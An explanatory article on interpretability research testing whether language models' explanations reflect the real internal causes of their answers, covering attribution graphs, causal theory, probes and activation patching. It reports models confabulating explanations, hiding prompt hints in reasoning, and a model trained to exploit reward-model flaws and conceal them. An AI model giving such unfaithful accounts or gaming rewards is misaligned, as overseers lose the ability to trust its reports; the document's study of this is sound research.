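# Whether interpretability methods can reveal unreported internal causes of model outputs

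## What is an unreported internal cause?

An unreported internal cause is something in a large language model's computation that contributed to an output but is missing from the model's explanation of that output. Such a model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. When a user asks why it gave an answer, it usually produces a reason, but that reason is also predicted text and can omit or misstate what produced the answer. Interpretability researchers hope to find unreported causes by inspecting the network directly and altering parts of it.

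For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any working. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it does this. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each stand for a recognisable concept, and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on that one prompt. The model used two parallel routes and combined their results to get 95. One route estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding a feature for a total near 92. The other route determined the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeding a feature for a total ending in 5.

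The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. This is the usual school method, but neither route in the graph contains a carry. A graph of the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of addition features, so the conversational wording had not changed the computation.

An attribution graph describes an approximate copy of the model, so on its own it is only a hypothesis about the real one. Researchers tested this hypothesis by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which keeps the right tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92, so the fit is not exact. A citation task gave a cleaner result. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active when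 Haiku fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the year is the volume number plus 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a possible explanation, and a plausible one, for why the model describes a different method of addition from the one it uses. The model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, while having to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without that guide. The example is also a success from a method that often fails, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

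### How a transformer produces text

Claude, like nearly every leading language model, is a transformer, which works on tokens (words, fragments of words or punctuation marks). At each token's position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude models, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that each layer of the network reads and adds to in turn. Attention components bring in information from other positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately. An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at one layer and one position, and a feature is a direction in the space of possible activations.

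At the first layer the residual stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token. By the last layer it holds what the network needs to predict the next one:

P(next token) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream after the last layer, norm rescales it, W_U is a fixed matrix that produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run from input to prediction. To write a sentence, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass. Haiku uses both of its routes to 95 within one forward pass, so the arithmetic does not appear in the text.

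A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. A longer prompt gives the network more to process in parallel but adds no layers. A model can get around this limit by writing, because a result from the last layers can be output as a token that enters the next pass at the first layer. A hundred written tokens therefore allow a hundred passes in sequence. Models do this when they write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before a final answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare it to working memory and point out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the written text. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply long strings of elements from a mathematical group while writing down the running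 product. The models solved strings of every length tested, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased the running product.

The written chain of thought can help produce the model's answer, but that doesn't mean it correctly describes how the model reached that answer. He and colleagues' proofs that the chain is necessary would hold even if no person could read it, and Korbak and colleagues warn that other relevant reasoning may never appear in it.

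In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), Dalton had Olmo-3-7B, an open-weights model, write out multi-digit sums step by step. In the fully trained version, blocking the network's access to its written statements about carries disturbed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did, so "I carried the 1" may well name a cause there. Simple classifiers could also read the carries off the activations. But when Dalton replaced activations with those from a matched problem with the opposite carry, none of 64 attempts produced the full answer expected from the changed carry. The model may not use that internal information, or the replacement may have been made in the wrong place. A quantity is not a cause of the answer just because a researcher can read it off the activations.

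### What models report, and when

A self-report, in the broad sense used here, is anything a model says about why it answered as it did or what is going on inside it. Reasoning written before an answer can help produce that answer, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between reasoning generated with a response and explanation after it.

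Haiku made its remark about carrying after it gave the answer, in new forward passes that took in the question and the number 95 as text. Attention also gives such passes some access to what the network computed at earlier positions, so a later explanation could in principle draw on the original computation. It could also be a reconstruction from the text alone, just as anyone who knows school arithmetic could explain someone else's sum.

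Researchers can also ask a model about its present internal state rather than an earlier answer. In an experiment in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before it replied, they found a pattern in its activations linked to the word "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", Claude said that it had been thinking of rugby. The report therefore depended on the internal state rather than merely coinciding with it. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a report as genuine introspection only if the internal state is causally connected to the report's content.

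A report about causes must also identify something that affected the output. A model may correctly report that a concept was active while it worked on a problem, even though the concept had no effect on its answer. If the model gives that concept as a reason for its answer, it is wrong about the reason.

### How a cause drops out of a report

Sometimes the model could have mentioned a cause and did not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite tests in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, about 39%. The suggestion sits in the prompt, but it can change the answer only by way of the network's activations. Since both models do mention it on some occasions, it is evidently the sort of thing they can report, and omission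 is the natural reading of their silence on the others. (The rates alone can't show that it was within reach every time.)

Other causes may never reach the processes that produce reports. Anthropic gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the small set of word-linked patterns that its reports draw on. Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Some other part of the computation still registered the language and controlled the writing, but did not correct the answer about which language it was. In an unedited model the two would agree, and the report would look well informed. Anthropic estimates that the reportable patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. It describes the rest as less reportable,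 which does not mean that no report could reach it.

A model can also give a false account in place of the real cause. This is usually called confabulation when the account gives no sign of being made up. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, along with a user's claim that the final answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which the cosine came to 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to reach 4. The attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers inhibited the features for "4", "5" and division by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written calculation reached the new one.

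These failures can occur together, and researchers disagree about how to classify the addition example. Barez and colleagues treat it as an omission because the model left out its lookup-table shortcuts, and they call the explanation "lossy, not false". Part of the explanation does match the graph, since the model combined 6 and 9 to get a final 5. But "not false" seems too generous, because the model also claimed to have used a carry, and the graph contains none. The reply looks more like a false account that filled a gap, though attribution graphs capture only part of the computation and a carry could be in the part they miss. A graph of the answer "95" cannot show whether the two real routes influenced the explanation.

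None of this shows that a model means to hide anything. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score outputs during training. Its training also penalised it for mentioning those flaws, which explains why it didn't disclose them when asked. Imitating human explanations would be enough to produce Haiku's story about carrying, without any such penalty. To show that a model intends to conceal something, a researcher would have to find and test another internal cause, one that represents the matter to be hidden and makes the model less likely to mention it. Even a penalty on certain statements doesn't establish intent, since it might only make those words rarer.

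### Faithful and plausible explanations

Haiku's explanation is convincing because it describes how a person would do the sum. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard argument against relying on how convincing an explanation is, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the model's output. They trace this use of "faithful" back to 1985. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the system's actual reasoning.

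Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness. If the raters already understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answer.

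They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out and would fail a strict standard. Barez and colleagues likewise ask that the conclusion really depend on the steps in the chain of thought, that no critical cause be missing and that the reasoning be sound, but not that every internal computation be listed. They concede that soundness is not a strict requirement. A model that made a mistake and accurately described it would still have explained itself faithfully. The other criteria are hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which make differing assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models.

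For some purposes, an explanation only needs to justify an answer, not report what caused it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model asked for its reasons gives a justification in terms of the subject matter, not a trace of its activations, and that people likewise have no access to the workings of their own brains. Haiku's reply is a sound justification, because carrying the one does show that 36 and 59 make 95. That is enough for a pupil checking homework, but not for someone who wants to know whether a model's medical advice was based on the symptoms or on a hint in the prompt, because the model may be able to give a good justification in either case.

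The two questions are whether models' reports track the causes of their outputs, and whether methods that inspect and alter the network can find causes the reports miss.

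## What makes something a cause of an output?

Answering both questions requires a way to tell a cause of an output from something that only accompanies it. A falling barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses this case in its survey of theories that tie causation to manipulation. One of these theories is interventionism, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and a 2003 book by the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y.

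An intervention on X must be "surgical," meaning that any change in Y comes about only through X. Some ways of changing X don't meet this requirement. If an experimenter checks the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms. Patients given a useless drug may recover through a placebo effect, even though the drug itself does nothing. The requirement is hard to meet in a neural network, because overwriting one activation can disturb the computation in ways unrelated to the information the activation carried.

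Critics object that the account is circular, since intervening on X means causing X to change. Interventionists mostly accept this and give up on defining causation in non-causal terms. The test is still useful, because a researcher can know how an edit acts on X without knowing whether X acts on Y. The account also doesn't require that a person could carry out the intervention. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides because the tides would change if something altered that gravity.

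### Equations and effects

A causal model consists of variables and structural equations, each of which determines one variable from others. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) models a forest fire with a variable that is 1 if lightning strikes or someone lights a match. Each equation runs in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program, so changing the lightning can change the fire, but putting out the fire does not change whether lightning struck. Intervening on a variable, which Pearl writes as do(X = x), means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. The probability of a storm is high given a low barometer reading, but given do(reading = low) it is the same as the ordinary chance of a storm.

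A transformer's forward pass already has this form. Each activation is a known function of earlier ones, nothing feeds back within the pass, and a researcher can overwrite any value and recompute the rest. Interpretability researchers therefore have all the equations, which economists and neuroscientists have to guess at, but they lack a set of variables that mean something to a person.

An influence can also travel by several routes, and Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions that separate them. Suppose that a prompt either contains a hint that the answer is B (X = 1) or does not (X = 0). Let M, the mediator, be the number of sentences in the model's written reasoning that favour B, and let Y be the model's score for B. Take these invented equations:

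M = 2X

Y = X + 3M + 2XM

Without the hint, M and Y are both 0. With it, M is 2 and Y is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11. Y(x, m) is the score when a researcher sets X to x and M to m. M(x) is the value M takes when X is x, and Y(x) is the score when the researcher sets only X, so that M takes the value M(x). E is an average over cases, which makes no difference here because there is only one case.

- Total effect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = 11.
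- Controlled direct effect, with M held at a chosen m: E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)], which is 1 when m = 0 and 5 when m = 2.
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)] = 1. The prompt contains the hint, but the model gets the reasoning it would have written without it.
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)] = 6. The prompt lacks the hint, but the model gets the reasoning it would have written with it.

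The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 7, but the total effect is 11. The missing 4 comes from the term 2XM, which is nonzero only when both the hint and the reasoning are present. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Keeping the hint but removing the reasoning it produced lowers the score from 11 to 1, so the reverse indirect effect is −10 and the total is 1 − (−10) = 11. Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but transformers are not linear. The percentage of a hint's effect that a researcher attributes to the written reasoning therefore depends on what the researcher held fixed.

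One of Pearl's examples shows that a drug can cure a patient even when its natural direct and indirect effects are both zero. The patient takes aspirin if and only if he gets the drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it is calculated with aspirin held at the amount he would have taken without the drug, which is none. The natural indirect effect is also zero if aspirin alone does nothing for his illness.

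Natural effects are hard to measure in people because the experimenter would have to observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a network, a researcher can easily run the same prompt with and without a hint and move text or activations from one run into the other, which is the idea behind activation patching.

### Three ways to connect a state, a report and an answer

Let S be an internal state, R the model's report of its reasons and A its answer. In a chain, S influences R and R influences A, so the state affects the answer through the written reasoning. In a fork, S influences R and A separately, as air pressure influences both the barometer and the storm. In an afterthought, S produces A, and the model then writes R with A already in its context.

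In all three structures the report and the answer will usually agree, so a convincing match between them is no evidence for any one of the three. Interventions can separate them:

| Structure | Edit R | Edit S | Edit S but keep A as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: S → R → A | A changes | R and A change | R changes |
| Fork: S → R and S → A | A stays the same | R and A change | R changes |
| Afterthought: S → A, then R | A stays the same | A changes, and R may change to suit it | R stays the same |

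Haiku mentioned carrying the 1 after it gave its answer, so the remark can't have caused the answer, but the addition features may also have influenced the explanation. To find out, a researcher could leave 95 in the text, edit what those features pass on to later forward passes, and see whether the explanation changes. Anthropic's experiment with the silently chosen sport tested this kind of link, from internal state to report. Dalton tested the link from report to answer by blocking Olmo's access to its written carries.

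A real model can mix these structures, with part of a state's influence passing through the written reasoning and part bypassing it. Editing S while holding R at its original wording isolates the part that bypasses the reasoning. Edits to R need care, because if the rewritten reasoning is clumsy or contradicts the prompt, the answer may change just because the text is strange.

Whether a model mentions a cause is thus separate from whether that cause affected the output. In a fork, the model can name S correctly even though naming it has no effect on the answer. In a chain, the model can misdescribe S, and the false description can then determine the answer. Editing R can show whether its words affect the answer, but not whether they are true. Checking their truth also requires identifying S and editing it.

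### When removing a cause changes nothing

Suppose two features are active in a network and either is enough to produce the answer B, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. A researcher removes one feature and the model still answers B. She restores it, removes the other and gets B again. If she stops there, she will conclude that neither feature matters, although removing both would change the answer.

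The simple counterfactual test has a standard problem when two features are present and either alone would produce the output B. Under this test, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. David Lewis made the test the basis of a theory of causation in 1973, and he also counted C as a cause when a chain of such dependences connects it to E. Neither version counts either feature as a cause of B, because B does not depend on either one while the other is present.

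Halpern and Pearl address this by looking for dependence under a contingency. With the second feature switched off, the answer depends on the first, so the first is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the second. They have to restrict the contingencies, or almost anything would count as a cause. Roughly, as long as the candidate cause keeps its actual value, the outcome must stay the same under the contingency, even if only part of the contingency is applied and even if other variables return to their actual values.

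Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced this with something simpler. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some other value x′, and some set of other variables (possibly empty), such that setting X to x′ while freezing those variables at their actual values would prevent the outcome.
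3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

X can be a group of variables. In the example, the newer definition doesn't allow the second feature to be switched off as background, because it was in fact on. The cause is therefore the two features together, and each is only "part of a cause". If the answer had needed both features, each would have been a cause by itself, so the newer definition distinguishes two situations that the older one treats alike. Halpern writes that he knows of no way to argue convincingly that any definition is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

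The choice between the two definitions hardly matters for interpretability, since under both the researcher has to change the features together. She may have to change many of them, though. Halpern discusses an election won by 17 votes to 2, where no single voter makes a difference and eight would have to switch sides to reverse the result. Similarly, if a network's answer depends on many weak features, removing them one at a time would not reveal any of them as a cause.

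*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Its evidence includes the fact that engineers can prune large parts of a trained model without losing much performance. If redundancy is that common, tests on individual components will systematically miss causes.

Preemption is a related problem, in which one cause acts and prevents another from acting. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later even without hers. Her throw therefore fails the simple test for a cause, though it plainly is one. On Halpern's definition, her throw counts as a cause if the model includes a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. His rock did not hit it, so we can hold that variable at "no", and the bottle would then stay whole without Suzy's throw. Holding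 variables fixed in this way doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes the same problem in neural networks, where attention components called backup heads take over another head's work when a researcher removes that head. Removing the main head may therefore barely change the output, even if that head helped produce it in the original run. As in Suzy's case, the solution is to hold the backup heads at their activity from the original run and then remove the main head. Halpern and Pearl conclude more generally that a causal model can identify the actual cause only if it includes a variable that would have differed if the other candidate had been responsible. The recorded activity of the backup heads serves this purpose here, as the side on which the bullet entered might in a murder trial.

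Their definition also implies that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. In one of their examples, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not give him a second dose, which would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment did not cause him to be alive, because without it he would have been treated on Tuesday and lived. Similarly, even if every arrow on a path from a feature to an output in an attribution graph is correct, the path does not prove that the feature caused the output, though it is a reason to test the feature.

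Researchers are still refining these definitions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts Halpern's version and lists several successors, none of which returns to the simple test. One successor defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome.

### The right contrast and the right amount of detail

"Why did the model say 95?" can mean several things, depending on what else it might have said. Halpern and Pearl discuss a case in which heavy rain in April kept a forest from burning in May, and lightning set it alight in June. The rain caused the fire to happen in June rather than May, though it sounds absurd to say that the rain caused the fire. To handle such cases, they require that a specified alternative would have happened had the cause been different, rather than only that the outcome would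 not have happened.

In Haiku's case, suppressing the features for the final 6 turned 95 into 98. Those features help explain why the model said 95 rather than 98, but not why its answer was in the nineties, since it stayed there without them. A causal claim also needs to specify what the cause is compared with. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" is a different test from deleting it, and the two edits could give different results without either being a mistake.

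A cause can also be described more or less specifically. *Proportionality* (2021) presents a well-known example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets and pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo holds that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red. He also makes the stronger claim that it is false to say the target's being scarlet caused her to peck.

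Yablo's talk *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* gives the exact principle. One candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. In Yablo's sense, red is part of scarlet, since anything scarlet is red and something more. A cause must not be screened off by any of its parts, and it must screen off anything it is part of. Red meets both conditions in Sophie's case. Scarlet is too specific, since she would also have responded to a crimson target, and "coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a green one.

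Yablo uses the principle against the argument that mental states cause nothing because brain states are already enough to cause behaviour. If his headache would have made him wince whichever neural state had realised it, the headache is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the particular neural state. For the same reason, interpretability researchers can justify talking about features, even though the full list of numbers in an activation already determines what comes next. Many slightly different activations could contain Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature, and if all of them lead to an answer ending in 5, the feature is a better-proportioned cause than any one of those activations. "The model was doing arithmetic" would be too broad, because doing arithmetic doesn't guarantee a 5.

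Yablo's stronger claim, that a cause must be proportional to its effect, is harder to accept. Some intervention on the full activation would also change the answer, so an interventionist has to count the activation as a cause. Proportionality works better as a way of choosing among causes than as a condition for being one. One network can therefore have true causal descriptions at several levels of detail, which is the subject of work on causal abstraction.

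Some causes of an output also precede the prompt. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. For a language model, the prompt and the activations it produces are triggering causes, while training is a structuring cause because it shaped the weights that give those activations their effects.

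People who ask why a model behaved as it did may want either the triggering cause or the structuring cause. For example, in the case of the model that exploited flaws in reward models, a feature active at the time might explain why it kept quiet in one conversation, and the penalty during training might explain why such a feature would keep it quiet. Editing activations tests the first explanation, but testing the second would require retraining the model without the penalty, even after the feature has been found. Dretske drew the distinction to show that what a state represents can be a structuring cause of behaviour even when biological events trigger it.

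### Reasons and causes

People usually explain what they did by giving reasons, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether those reasons are causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes, until Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" largely overturned that consensus. The essay, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), lists Elizabeth Anscombe, Gilbert Ryle, Stuart Hampshire and A. I. Melden among those who had urged philosophers to stop treating reasons as causes.

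Davidson reports several arguments that reasons are not causes. One is that a reason makes an action intelligible by redescribing it and placing it in a pattern of beliefs, aims and rules. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we understand what he was doing without having discovered any mechanism. Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. People also seem to know their own reasons without observation or evidence, which is not how they normally learn about causes.

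Davidson's main reply is that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that being the reason why he did it. A driver approaching a turn may know that he ought to signal but raise his arm to wave to a friend. Davidson proposes that such cases lack a causal connection between the reason and the action. A person's "primary reason" consists of an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind, and it explains the action only if it caused it.

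Davidson also answers the other arguments. Redescribing something does not exclude causation, since calling an injury a burn redescribes it by its cause. A causal claim doesn't require a known law either, since a person can see that a rock broke a window without being able to predict which blows break which windows. And people can be wrong about their own reasons. In Davidson's example, a man who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be mistaken about which motive made him do it.

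*Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's account has created confusion about what reasons are, and offers a "minimal and formal" alternative meant to keep the agent's own reasons in the explanation. Even if giving reasons is not reporting causes, that would not justify Haiku's reply, because "carried the 1" describes a step the model supposedly performed, not a consideration in favour of 95.

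Davidson's point applies to a model's justifications without assuming that the model has desires. He explains what it would mean for the poisoner to have acted on one motive rather than the other, but he offers no experiment for finding out which it was. An interventionist would remove the wish to spare Charles pain, leave the other motive in place and see whether the poisoning still happened. Nobody can do this to a person, but a researcher can at least try it on a network. If either motive alone would have been enough, though, removing one won't change the outcome.

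## How do researchers test for causes inside a network?

Before researchers can edit a candidate cause, they have to find it among the thousands of numbers in each activation. They often start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a statement is true. She runs the model on many statements that she knows to be true or false and records the activation h at one layer each time. Then she fits a direction w and a constant b so that

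P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The product w · h measures how far the activation points along w, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe also works on new statements, the property is decodable at that layer.

A decodable property may have no effect on the output, as with the carries in Olmo's sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons. The probe may have picked up something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise, even when the activations don't contain the property.

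Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on the last problem. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict those labels. The network can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's own learning. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. In an invented example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 5 points, while one that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly compares its probes with control probes trained on shuffled labels, because a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain of thought.

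High selectivity means that the information is in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by removing properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measuring how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing that property changed the predictions.

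A probe can also miss a cause. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a small vision model that counts the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes on the activations at the objects' positions predicted the count poorly, yet replacing those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layers, probes at the same positions were over 90% accurate, but replacing the activations did not change the answer. A plausible explanation is that by the final layers the count had already moved to the position used to produce the answer, so the copies elsewhere no longer affected it.

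Language models show the same mismatch. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), a word's category could often be read from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but the directions that contained it only weakly controlled the model's predictions. The same caution applies to newer ways of reading activations, such as the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, and activation verbalizers, language models trained to describe activations.

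### Activation patching

The standard test of whether a network uses an activation is to replace it with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with two prompts that differ in one fact. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The other prompt, called corrupted because it leads to a different answer, is "The Louvre is in". A researcher then proceeds as follows:

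1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Rome", then repeat with other activations.

The usual measure is the logit difference z, which is the model's raw score for "Rome" minus its raw score for "Paris". Dividing by the gap between the two unedited runs gives a normalised effect:

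effect = (z_patched − z_corrupted) / (z_clean − z_corrupted)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that z is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If patching one activation raises it from −3 to 3, the effect is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the output, and 1 means it moved the output as far as changing the whole prompt would. The denominator is Pearl's total effect, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also uses as its unit. Effects need not add up to 1, and another activation could have an effect of 0.6, so 0.75 doesn't mean that the activation is responsible for three quarters of the answer.

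A positive result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Patching from the Louvre to the Colosseum will not reveal what makes the model answer with a place at all, because a place completes both prompts. The researcher could patch from the Italian prompt, "Il Colosseo è dentro", to find where the model represents the prompt's language. She could use "The Colosseum is in the country of" to find what makes the model answer with a city rather than a country.

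The measure of a patch's effect can also be misleading. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability, because adding 2 to a raw score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference also changes when a patch only damages the model, because the damage weakens its preference for "Paris". In the invented example, a patch that left the model with no preference would make z equal to 0, an effect of 3/8, without supplying any information about Rome. They therefore recommend checking the scores for the two answers separately.

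Patching can also go in the other direction. Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, and putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Suppose that component C produces the answer from the outputs of A and B:

| How C works | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
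|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The answer is lost |
| C needs either A or B | The answer returns | No effect |

A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss A entirely, and the bottom right cell is the problem of overdetermination again.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring that neuron in a corrupted run brings back "Prize", but only because its saved value already includes the information the head copied. Researchers can separate the two steps with path patching, which sends the replaced activation to one later component while the others receive the original.

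### Ablation and steering

When there is no suitable second prompt, researchers can instead remove a component, which is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with its value from another prompt. If that prompt is the corrupted one, resample ablation is the same as the necessity test just described.

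Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to 0 removes whatever information it carried, but also gives the later layers an input they never received in training. The output may then change only because that input was unusual. Replacing the activation with its average, 10, is safer, but averaging many components may still create a combination that no real prompt produces. A value resampled from another prompt does occur naturally, but it brings in information from that prompt and may conflict with the rest of the run.

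In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the way researchers corrupt a prompt can change which components seem important. They also found tentative evidence that some methods push models outside their normal range. They recommended swapping words for similar ones rather than adding random noise. Zero ablation is still used where there is nothing to swap. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes it for cases without a contrasting pair, with a warning that it inherently takes the model outside its normal range.

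Ablation can also make a component look less important than it was, because backup heads may compensate for its removal. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that had added 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only about 0.6. Holding the backup heads at their recorded activity, as in the case of Suzy's rock, would show the full drop of 2.

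Steering adds something rather than removing it. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength α and replaces the activation h with

h + αv.

A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that have some property minus the average on prompts that lack it. Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but the network may never use that direction when it isn't being steered. A large α can also push the activation far outside its normal range.

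An intervention is more convincing when the researcher can predict where it will fail. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. At each token in turn, the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green". The edit changed the likely last word only when made at the line break. If the "green" feature just forced the model to say "green", the edit should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line.

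### When a patch creates its own pathway

An activation usually contains many kinds of information, so researchers often want to patch a single direction rather than the whole activation. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they change how far the activation h points along v to match the activation h′ from another run:

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains v until the patch has the desired effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

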